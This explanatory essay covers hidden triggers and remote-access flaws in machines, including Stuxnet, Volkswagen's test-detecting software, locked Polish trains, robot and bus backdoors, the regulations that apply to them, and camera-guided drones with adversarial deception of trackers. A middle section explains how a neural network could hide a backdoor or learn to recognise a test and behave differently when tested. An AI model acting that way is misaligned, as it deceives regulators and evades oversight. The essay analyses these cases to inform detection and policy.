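The speed attack was the second of two. The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* concentrates on the first, which was much more complex and was designed to damage the rotors by raising the gas pressure. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses an early version of Stuxnet, including how it identified its target. Schneier (2013) points out in *More on Stuxnet* that the first attack was the stealthier one, and that researchers found the simpler second attack comparatively soon after its release.

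An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet in June 2010 because it had spread to computers in Iran, not because anybody had investigated broken centrifuges. Symantec started work on it on 13 July, according to its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), but did not publish the condition about the drives until November. Langner's team had named the Iranian nuclear programme as the target on 16 September, but "nobody wanted to believe" this for months, according to The Langner Group's *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*. Even with the whole program available to them, specialists needed four months to work out what would set it off.

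The amount of damage is much less certain than the purpose of the code. In *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?*, the Institute for Science and International Security based its estimate of 1,000 on the number that Iran replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. But this type of centrifuge breaks often, and officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. Natanz had roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the time, so up to 900 a year could have failed without any sabotage. The damage can't be worked out from production figures. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher afterwards, but this doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because the operators could replace broken machines quickly and output remained far below what the design promised.

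### How Volkswagen's engine software recognised a test

Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers, a driver follows a published sequence of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. One American test, the FTP-75, lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. The fixed conditions allow regulators to compare results between cars, but software can easily recognise them.

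Volkswagen had a practical reason to cheat. A diesel engine can reduce its emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot, which builds up in a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

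In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's hidden mode operated. Bosch supplied the engine computers and wrote their code, and Volkswagen adapted them to each car by setting numerical constants. The team found strong evidence that Bosch created the hidden mode and Volkswagen enabled it. Much of their material came from websites for people who modify car engines, so they could not be certain that every Bosch document was genuine. They did check that the key parts matched the code.

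Bosch's documentation calls the test detector an "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software treated the car as under test unless the temperature or air pressure was extreme. It then checked for signs of ordinary driving.

| Signal | What ruled out a test |
|---|---|
| Temperature of coolant, fuel and oil at the start | Below −50 °C or above 140 °C in one version |
| Air pressure at the start | Below 795 hectopascals in the same version, typical of an altitude of 2,000 metres |
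| Time since the driver first pressed the accelerator | More than a set limit |
| Engine revolutions since the start | More than a set limit |
| Distance covered in the time since the car set off | Outside the limits for every test on file |
| Steering wheel angle, in some software from December 2014 | More than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second |

Almost any drive would pass the temperature and pressure checks, so they did little to separate tests from ordinary trips. The comparison of distance with time was much more selective. For each test, the constants described two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance d that a car could have covered after t seconds:

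d_min(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_max(t)

The software kept the exhaust clean until the car had strayed outside the curves for every test, then switched to its road settings. A car at a steady 100 km/h would cover 52 kilometres in the time that the FTP-75 takes to cover 17.8, so it would leave that test's curves early in the drive. Software from 2007 had five pairs of curves, and later versions had seven and then ten. Some of the added pairs were so loose that one matched ten different tests. The steering check applied to these loose pairs, presumably because a car on rollers goes straight while a driver on a road soon has to turn.

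The software kept the car running clean unless it had ruled out a test. A car that ran dirty during a test would fail, whereas running clean on a shopping trip only made it cleaner than Volkswagen needed. General Motors had used a cruder version of the idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine used a richer, dirtier fuel mixture whenever it was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

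In Volkswagen's road mode, the software could change the fuel injection and send less exhaust back into the engine. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, roughly half a million of them in the United States.

### Road measurements and code analysis

The first strong evidence came from road tests. In 2014 Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University published emissions measurements of three diesel cars, taken with portable instruments on ordinary American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly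 stayed within the limit. California's regulator began to investigate, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of cheating. Contag and colleagues point out that the Passat software with the steering check dates from December 2014, after the Californian investigation had begun.

Ordinary driving triggered Volkswagen's hidden mode, so the mode was active on nearly every longer trip but almost never appeared in the laboratory. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test many times without finding it, but a single long drive was enough to reveal it. Field measurement is therefore a strong defence against software that detects tests, but it would do little against a trigger like Stuxnet's, which almost no plant in the world would have set off.

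A high reading on the road also does not prove that a car has a hidden mode. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by an average factor of more than six, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The makers argued that the rules allowed them to reduce emission control in certain conditions. The rules do contain exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage, so proving a hidden mode requires establishing what the software responds to and why.

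One way to find a hidden mode is to make the manufacturer disclose it. American rules require a manufacturer to list every device of this kind, justify it and state what it senses, whereas European rules differed on how a maker obtained an exemption (ICCT, 2016). Such a list depends on the maker's honesty, though, and Volkswagen left its detector out. Testers can also vary the conditions of a test and watch for a sudden change. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* introduces a seven-step method for doing this without access to the code and illustrates it with two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

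Contag and colleagues searched the software itself for code that could detect an emissions test. Their program, CurveDiff, looks for places where the code compares one value with both an upper and a lower curve, extracts the curves and checks whether a known emissions test fits between them. It successfully analysed 924 of 963 copies of Volkswagen software, in under two minutes each on average, and found a potential test detector in 406. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In 247, the program confirmed that the detector influenced the choice of exhaust recirculation settings.

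These counts refer to software files, and the team did not drive the cars. The files came from car enthusiasts and Volkswagen's repair portal, so 44 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of cars on the road. CurveDiff finds only detectors that resemble Volkswagen's, so the team had to find the one in the Fiat 500X by hand. That detector used a timer. The car's catalyst stores nitrogen oxides and needs frequent cleaning, which uses extra fuel. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds of driving, about the length of a standard test, the software cleaned the catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged this one when the study appeared.

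Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded in a UC San Diego news release that laboratory testing on rollers was "just not enough anymore". A survey by D'Argenio and Köhl covers more rigorous methods, some that analyse the code and others that treat the car as a closed box.

### The Polish trains that would not start

In the Volkswagen case, the manufacturer confessed. In Poland, the manufacturer, Newag, denies everything and is suing the people who accused it.

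Newag delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. When the trains were due for a major overhaul in 2021, Newag bid for the work but lost to an independent workshop, SPS. By April 2022, SPS could not get the trains to start. According to the railway news site RAILTARGET, Newag blamed a "safety system" that did not appear in 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

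Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair* describes how the group compared the code of working trains with that of locked ones. They reported that under certain conditions the train's computer changed values in its permanent memory, after which the train would not run. They also found the GPS coordinates of Polish railway workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. They got the first train moving shortly before the operator could have cancelled SPS's contract.

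Accounts of the trigger differ. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* describes a single condition, spending ten days at the coordinates of a competing workshop, and 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* gives a similar account. Gizmodo lists entering certain areas and standing still for ten days as separate triggers. The conditions may have varied between trains, since Gizmodo also mentions a train that locked every year on 21 December. The combined condition would be harder to discover by accident, because a train may stand idle for ten days in its own depot, but neither acceptance tests nor daily service would keep it that long in a rival's workshop.

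Newag set out its side in a 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?"). The company denies ever building in anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It says it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. In its view, SPS took on the overhaul without the necessary software, licence or skills, then paid hackers to break into a safety system illegally. Newag suggests that tampering could have caused various faults. 404 Media reports that the company demanded that the repaired trains be withdrawn from service.

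Some of this is plausible. A workshop without the right software might well fail to restart a complex train, and Newag has a reputation to protect. But neither point would explain why a train's code contained the coordinates of rival workshops. Dragon Sector cannot have caused the original failures, because SPS hired the group after the trains had refused to start. In a statement in Railway Technology, the group also says that it left the controllers' code unmodified and that nobody can update this software remotely. If so, whoever installed the locks needed physical access to the trains, whereas machines with undisclosed remote connections could be locked without it. The strongest evidence would be an independent comparison of software that Newag delivered with software from the locked trains.

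The courts have not settled the matter. In 2024 Newag was already suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages, Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. By March 2026 Newag had two suits, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). It is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for harm to its reputation. Some of the defendants are individual members of Dragon Sector. The Polish competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices, although Newag says the same authority declined to start antitrust proceedings in 2022.

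### When the condition lies in learned parameters

In all three cases, investigators could point to a condition in the code, whether a range of frequencies, a pair of curves or a set of coordinates. A neural network has no comparable condition that they could read.

Suppose a train's software locks the train whenever it is inside one workshop yard in Poland. In ordinary code, the rule needs four coordinates for the edges of the yard, and an investigator who finds them can look them up on a map. A neural network trained to do the same thing could spread the rule over thousands of parameters, none of which is a coordinate the investigator could look up.

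With so few inputs, the investigator could still find the yard by trial and error. Poland covers about 312,000 square kilometres, or roughly 3 million areas of that size, and a computer can run a small network on one point in each. If the lock also depends on the number of idle days, from 1 to 30, there are still only about 94 million combinations to test. But if the network takes in a camera picture, there are too many possible inputs to test. Even a 10,000-pixel picture in pure black and white has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The investigator then has to guess what kind of trigger to look for. Tools that search for backdoors in neural networks rely on similar guesses.

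Comparing two copies, as Dragon Sector did, would also reveal less. When two versions of a program differ by one added rule, the comparison reveals that rule. Further training usually changes a large share of a network's parameters by small amounts, so a comparison would prove that somebody had altered the network without showing what the alteration does. CurveDiff relied on hundreds of versions of Bosch's software using the same function to look up a curve, but two networks with the same backdoor need not share any such part.

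Ordinary code can also provide evidence of intent. The Fiat documentation labels one set of rules "homologation", the term for official approval of a vehicle, and the other "real driving". Nobody could accidentally write ten pairs of curves that follow official emissions tests. A neural network, however, might learn to recognise a test without anybody planning it. If engineers trained an engine controller to keep emissions low on recorded test drives and save fuel on all others, it could learn to tell the two apart, because that would be the easiest way to do well at both. Its parameters would look much the same whether the engineers had intended this or overlooked it. To establish intent, a prosecutor would need the training data and the engineers' records, which the manufacturer would normally hold.

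## Remote access built into robots and vehicles, and the security rules for them

An attacker hardly needs a hidden trigger if a machine already accepts remote commands and has the same password as thousands of others. Manufacturers build remote connections into robots and vehicles to diagnose faults and install updates. A newly discovered connection may be a *maintenance function* built for support, may contain a *flaw*, a mistake that lets outsiders use it too, or may serve a deliberate hidden mode. The connection can look the same in all three cases, so evidence of intent and disclosure matters as much as the technical findings.

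### The case for fixing ordinary flaws first

There is a good argument that shared passwords, open maintenance channels and poor encryption are a more immediate danger than attacks on learning. Most of the harder attacks take new effort for each victim. FusionRipper's attacker, for example, has to follow one car and measure its position to within centimetres. A poisoned model can reach many robots, but only if their makers choose to download it. If 11,000 robots share a password that takes a day to extract, an attacker can use it on all of them after that day, whereas extracting a different password from each would take 30 years.

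Researchers also keep finding such flaws in products that people already own. In 2026 a researcher called tokay0 found that he could use a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). In 24 hours he saw the serial numbers of about 674,000 vacuums that seemed to have the command feature, but he took over only his own. Researchers found 14 flaws at the mower maker Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control, and could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts, as Olivier (2026) reports in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*. Two other researchers used administrator passwords left in the system to unlock and start connected cars from two manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major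 automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. Shark and the carmakers have since fixed their flaws.

In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79 per cent) over a network or from nearby, while eight required physical access to the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 without a login or any action by the user, and 127 had a confirmed fix.

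These counts don't show which danger is greater. They include only reported flaws, and a lidar that accepts light from other sources or a model that learned from bad demonstrations may never be listed. They also don't count attacks, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. But researchers have demonstrated poisoned robot models only on their own machines, whereas the ordinary flaws were in products on sale. The argument fails for satellite spoofing, which has already misled ships on a large scale and doesn't require a password.

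### One key for every humanoid

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the software, network traffic and Bluetooth connection of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. Owners send the robot its Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth. Every unit uses the same encryption key for these messages and fails to check their contents properly, so anybody within range who knows the key can take full control of the robot's computer.

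The G1 protects its configuration files with two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses another key shared by the whole fleet, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can decrypt that layer on all of them. The inner layer scrambles the data using a starting number with 2³² possible values. A computer making a million guesses a second could try them all in 72 minutes, but the team did not complete this search or fully work out how each robot gets its number.

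The study's other main finding is that the G1 sends data to servers that the study links to China, without clearly telling the robot's owner. During a ten-minute recording in September 2025, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, and which services were running. This information is useful for maintenance, but an owner might reasonably object to the robot sending it.

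The paper also calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but this evidence doesn't establish that. The researchers found microphone, camera and lidar data on the robot's internal network, along with software for sending video to a cloud service, but they acknowledge that they could not confirm any of the data left the robot. The traffic figures leave this uncertain. The paper gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. At that rate, the connection would carry almost 39 megabytes in five minutes, thousands of times the size of the decoded report. Either the rate was a brief peak or the team did not decode most of the traffic.

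In a second test, the team ran an AI hacking program on the robot. It mapped possible attacks on Unitree's cloud, but the researchers chose not to log in with the robot's credentials. The lead author's company, Alias Robotics, makes the program, and the paper recommends such programs as the defence. The paper also calls the G1's security the most mature the researchers have seen in a commercial robot. One of its tables lists the robot as having no built-in secret keys, which contradicts the paper's main finding.

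The evidence therefore points to serious flaws and a poorly disclosed maintenance function, but not to a hidden mode, because nobody found behaviour triggered by a secret condition.

A robot infected through the Bluetooth flaw can search for others within range and infect them, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, which makes the flaw more worrying than one that affects a single robot. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over a version of the G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability register of Spain's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the attacker needs neither pairing nor a password. Laflamme demonstrated the spread between robots only with two robots in one room. Unitree had already corrected a related fault that let any logged-in customer obtain a robot's secret key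 from the company's cloud service. In late August The Hacker News could not identify a repaired software version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree reportedly released one on 1 September, but Laflamme had not checked it.

### Garden robots under remote control

Yarbo sells a garden robot on tank treads that weighs about 200 pounds (91 kilograms) and can mow grass, blow leaves or clear snow. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, who also worked on the Unitree study, published a way to control these robots from anywhere. He could see about 11,000 of them through the company's servers, according to Sims in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*.

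All the robots had the same administrator password. If an owner changed it, the next software update changed it back. The robots also ran a remote login service that owners could not switch off. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a notice from AHA!, the security group through which Makris disclosed the flaw, says the service survives a factory reset. The notice calls it a backdoor, in the older sense of an undocumented way in rather than one trained into a model.

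The mobile app had a separate weakness. *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that every copy contained the same login details for Yarbo's message servers. Anybody who extracted them could read every robot's reports and use the serial numbers in those reports to send commands to any robot. The servers also did not check which robot a customer was entitled to control, so giving each customer a different login would not have been enough.

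*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes a demonstration at an owner's house in California, with the owner's permission. Makris took over the mower from Germany and drove it backwards onto Hollister, who was lying on the ground, until its weight pinned him down. The blades were off. The test showed that Makris could remotely control a heavy machine near a person, but not whether the mower would have detected somebody in front of it.

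Makris says he could also release the robot by command after somebody had pressed its emergency stop, and Sims reports he could restart a unit during an emergency shutdown. Hollister does not describe a test of this. If Makris is right, the button depends on software that an intruder can control. A stop button that physically cuts the motor's power would not have this weakness.

Yarbo first told Makris that his robot was secure and under his exclusive control. A day after publication, Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate. Its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann said the remote access came from older support functions that gave owners too little visibility or control, and that the mechanism for restoring deleted files was meant to protect the robot from accidental damage. The company disabled the remote connections and reset the passwords. In a later update, Yarbo (2026) reported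 that it had revoked the old shared credentials but was still developing separate ones for each robot. Kohlmann also promised that owners would be able to choose whether to install remote support, The Verge (2026) reported.

Yarbo is the hardest of the three cases to classify. The company built the access deliberately, did not document it and made it hard to remove, and AHA! classes it as hidden functionality. But the company could plausibly have built it for support, and the evidence doesn't show that the robots would do anything harmful without somebody logging in. The access looks like a concealed maintenance function with severe flaws. As of 11 June, CISA had received no reports of attackers exploiting the weaknesses in the app and servers.

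### A bus test inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air.

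Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, brakes or propulsion. It also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Newsday reports that the Danish operator Movia cited Norwegian advisers who found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

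This disagreement is partly about wording, since Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely but worries that somebody could stop them. Ruter and Yutong still contradict each other on whether the connection reaches systems that the bus needs to move. Ruter's account is more convincing than a general denial because Ruter inspected a bus, though it does not report stopping one over the connection.

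The evidence suggests that the remote access is meant for maintenance. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems were not well concealed, whereas a deliberate hidden mode would be. That argument is weak, because Ruter mainly cites the systems' loose integration as a reason they are easy to isolate. The bus has a single connection to the outside, so Ruter can disconnect the bus or delay an update until somebody has examined it.

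An operator could remove the SIM card, which Bus-News says cuts the connection at once, but the bus would then stop receiving wireless security updates. Yarbo delivered its repairs through the same kind of connection that had made its robots vulnerable.

### What autonomy adds to an intrusion

An intruder who wants to drive an ordinary vehicle remotely has to work out how its motors, brakes and steering respond. An autonomous machine already has software that controls these parts, so a simple command is enough. Makris steered a Yarbo robot in New York State with an on-screen joystick while watching through its cameras.

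Autonomy also removes the person who could intervene. If somebody stopped a Yutong bus remotely, the driver could warn the passengers and might be able to steer to the roadside. A driverless bus might stop in traffic, leaving its passengers to wait for help over the network connection the intruder used. Ruter compares today's buses to cars from 2016 and warns that the risk will grow as buses gain driver support and autonomy.

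An intruder who gets in through an ordinary security flaw can also carry out the more advanced attacks. Somebody who controls a car's computer can alter the lidar data without aiming a laser at the car, or replace its driving model with one that contains a backdoor. Changing the password afterwards would lock out the intruder but leave the backdoor in place. Fixing ordinary flaws therefore also helps protect against some attacks on learned models, though not when a model is already poisoned before it is downloaded.

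One possible advantage of an autonomous machine is that it may be able to detect a person in its path and stay still. This only helps if a remote user cannot override it.

### UN Regulation 155 and the security process

UN Regulation 155, from 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. In the EU, it has covered all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. The United States does not apply the regulation.

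A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process of finding and managing security risks. The manufacturer must then assess each type of vehicle, show that its countermeasures work and report its monitoring results at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, including false satellite messages, tampered updates, leftover developer passwords and abuse of access by staff. The manufacturer must also assess any relevant risks that the annex omits.

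The regulation therefore addresses ordinary flaws well and covers some kinds of spoofing. It does not name poisoned training data, so protection depends on whether a manufacturer and its assessors recognise the danger. It is weakest against a hidden mode that the manufacturer wants, because the manufacturer runs the process. Volkswagen could have guarded its engine software carefully against outsiders and still cheated. The regulation also does not cover mowers, humanoid robots, drones or ships.

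### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Developers of systems that keep learning after delivery must also limit how much a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

Article 15 applies directly to few of the machines in the cases above. For road vehicles, trains, marine equipment and civil aircraft, including drones, the Act only obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing laws for those products. The Act does not cover military systems. Article 15 originally applied to machinery, including factory robots and mowers, if AI performed a safety function and the law required an outside assessment. Under the compromise behind the 2026 amendments, it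 appears to apply to machinery only indirectly as well. That would leave medical robots, and AI safety components in traffic control and power supply, among the clearest cases of direct coverage.

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as traffic control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As a result, no manufacturer has to comply with Article 15 yet in late 2026.

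Its wording also focuses on attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A developer that plants a hidden mode in its own product is not a third party, so other parts of the Act would have to cover that case.

A different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers many of the ordinary flaws in products such as Yarbo's. Its main requirements, including protection against unauthorised access, apply from 11 December 2027.

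### American bans by country of origin

The US Department of Commerce's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans certain software and communications hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or direction. The software ban covers external communications and automated driving. It starts with model year 2027, so it already applies to new cars in late 2026. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030. The rule covers only passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms), which excludes city buses. It does not ban lidars or cameras as such.

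The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, took a broader approach to drones in December 2025, when it added drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale in the United States, but people can still buy and fly models approved earlier. In January 2026 the commission exempted some drones until 1 January 2027, including those on a Pentagon list of approved models and those with enough American content.

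The bans can reduce the risk that a foreign supplier misuses a maintenance connection or plants a hidden mode, but they do not make a receiver or camera harder to deceive.

| | False signals and altered objects | Mis-training | Hidden modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Names false satellite messages; other attacks fall under the general duty | Only under the general duty | Covers tampered parts and insiders, but depends on the manufacturer |
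| AI Act, Article 15 | Names adversarial examples | Names poisoned data and components | Covers outsiders' attacks, not the developer's own |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Not addressed | Only by excluding some suppliers' software | Excludes some Chinese and Russian suppliers |
| US drone measures | Not addressed | Only by excluding some products | Exclude new foreign models, with exemptions |

### Whether origin is a useful test

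Critics of origin bans argue that a product's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. Movia reports that the Norwegian advisers saw the problem in all vehicles with this kind of electronics, and Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also receives updates over the air. Domestic products can have hidden modes too. Volkswagen deceived regulators in its own country, and the company accused of locking Polish trains is Polish. Origin can also be hard to establish. Yarbo says its headquarters is in New York, while CISA's advisory lists China.

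Supporters can reply that whoever controls a machine's updates can change it after it passes a security test. A government may be able to force a company to make such a change, even if its engineers are honest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chinese law and the data that the G1 sends. Because searches for hidden modes are unreliable, excluding a supplier is one of the few precautions that do not depend on finding them.

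This reply is strongest for machines that a hostile government could stop in large numbers during a conflict. It is a poor reason to trust the remaining suppliers, whose passwords may be just as bad. It also gives other countries the same grounds for excluding American products.

Ruter has taken a less drastic approach, keeping its Yutong buses but putting its own barrier between them and the manufacturer. It is also setting stricter requirements for future purchases. The barrier can block a command to stop, and delaying updates gives engineers time to inspect ordinary code. But if a future update contains a trained driving model, they might not find a backdoor in it even if they delayed the update for months.

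## Drones that guide themselves when the radio link is jammed

When an enemy jams a remotely piloted drone's radio link, the drone loses its pilot. Ruter can cut a bus off from its manufacturer only because the bus still has a driver at the wheel. Both armies in Ukraine constantly jam drones' radio links. One answer is to let the drone finish its flight using its own camera, which makes it much harder to jam but gives the enemy a reason to try to fool the camera.

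### Why jamming works best near the target

A small attack drone usually has two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other sends the camera picture back. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally strong jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (5,000 / 500)² = 100 times stronger than the pilot's. Frequency hopping and directional antennas reduce the jammer's advantage, but it grows as the drone approaches its target, because defenders tend to place jammers beside whatever they are protecting. Hills and buildings can also block the link when the drone dives below the pilot's line of sight.

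If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its radio link 400 metres from a lorry, it needs another 14 seconds to arrive. A lorry driving at 36 km/h moves about 140 metres in that time, so a drone that held its last course would miss.

Both sides also use drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. A radio jammer cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video feed. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

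### How the camera takes over

A drone can navigate without a radio link or satellites by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the route, but it needs a tracker to follow a particular object. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An operator marks the target on a screen while the link still works. The software saves that image as a template, searches each new frame for the best match, and draws a box around it with a confidence score. The flight controls then keep the box in the middle of the picture. A drone built to follow people also keeps the box the same size to hold its distance, while an attack drone flies at the target.

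All of this can run on a small computer aboard the drone. A more ambitious design uses an image recogniser to find targets by itself, so no person chooses the particular vehicle it hits.

### What is known from Ukraine

Most figures on self-guided drones in Ukraine come from sellers or combatants, who have an interest in what they show. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That number indicates strong demand but doesn't measure how often the drones hit their targets.

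The best-known performance figure comes from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Bondar is independent of the makers, but her figure appears to rest on what people in Ukraine's forces and drone industry told her, not on a controlled comparison. The starting point is also doubtful. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew attack drones as a volunteer, reported in 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit their target, or 20–30 per cent if he included missions the unit had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. A rise to 75 per cent would be a fivefold improvement from 15 per cent but less than a doubling from 43 per cent.

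Ukraine's security service said that some of the 117 drones it sent against Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. Satellite pictures confirm that the raid destroyed bombers, but they cannot show what was steering each drone.

Captured hardware is better evidence than manufacturers' claims. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. It reported a computer module made by the American company Nvidia and software that navigates by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the terrain. The examiners belong to one side in the war, but they had less reason than the drone's maker to exaggerate its abilities. Such an examination establishes that the drones exist and fly, but nobody independent seems to have published figures on how often self-guided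 drones hit their targets, in 2025 or since.

### Tyres on the bombers

In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft against drones, and others suggested that the rubber hid the bombers' heat. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said instead that tyres on top of an aircraft make it hard for image-matching software to recognise the aircraft.

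A toy matching program shows how that could work. Divide the picture into n cells, each bright (+1) or dark (−1), and compare it with a stored template:

S = (t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₙpₙ) / n

Here tᵢ is cell i of the template and pᵢ is the same cell of the camera picture. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a bright aircraft fills half the cells, and dark tyres cover 40 per cent of it. One cell in five no longer matches the template, so the score drops to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a weapon that requires a score of at least 0.7 would reject the aircraft.

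Laying tyres doesn't require a copy of the software, as designing an adversarial sticker does, but the protection is weak. An attacker can recover most of the lost score by adding pictures of tyre-covered bombers to the stored set, at least until the ground crew rearranges the tyres. Moore has worked with such software and his account is plausible, but he is inferring Russian intentions, and there is no public evidence that tyres have saved a bomber.

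Decoys can lead a drone to attack a false target. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the concrete of its airbases, and both sides use inflatable or wooden copies of weapons. These fool people too, but a pilot watching live video may notice that an aircraft casts no shadow. A tracker that has locked on to a painted outline will follow it unless somebody programmed it to check for such signs. A heat camera could expose flat paint, though a heated dummy might look real on both heat and ordinary cameras.

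### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Xie and colleagues ran a controlled test of how to deceive camera-guided drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. Police forces use these drones, and stalkers can misuse them. When the person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker's box around the person shrinks to a small part of the pattern. A smaller box normally means that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer.

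The height of an object in the picture is proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance. If the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of its proper height, the drone restores the original size by flying in to

d_new = r × d

With r = 0.5, a drone following at 12 metres would stop at 6 metres. To draw it all the way in, the pattern must keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches.

The team tested three drones on sale to the public without knowing how their software worked, and flew each one ten times.

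| Drone | Starting distance | Drawn within 9 m | Drawn within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

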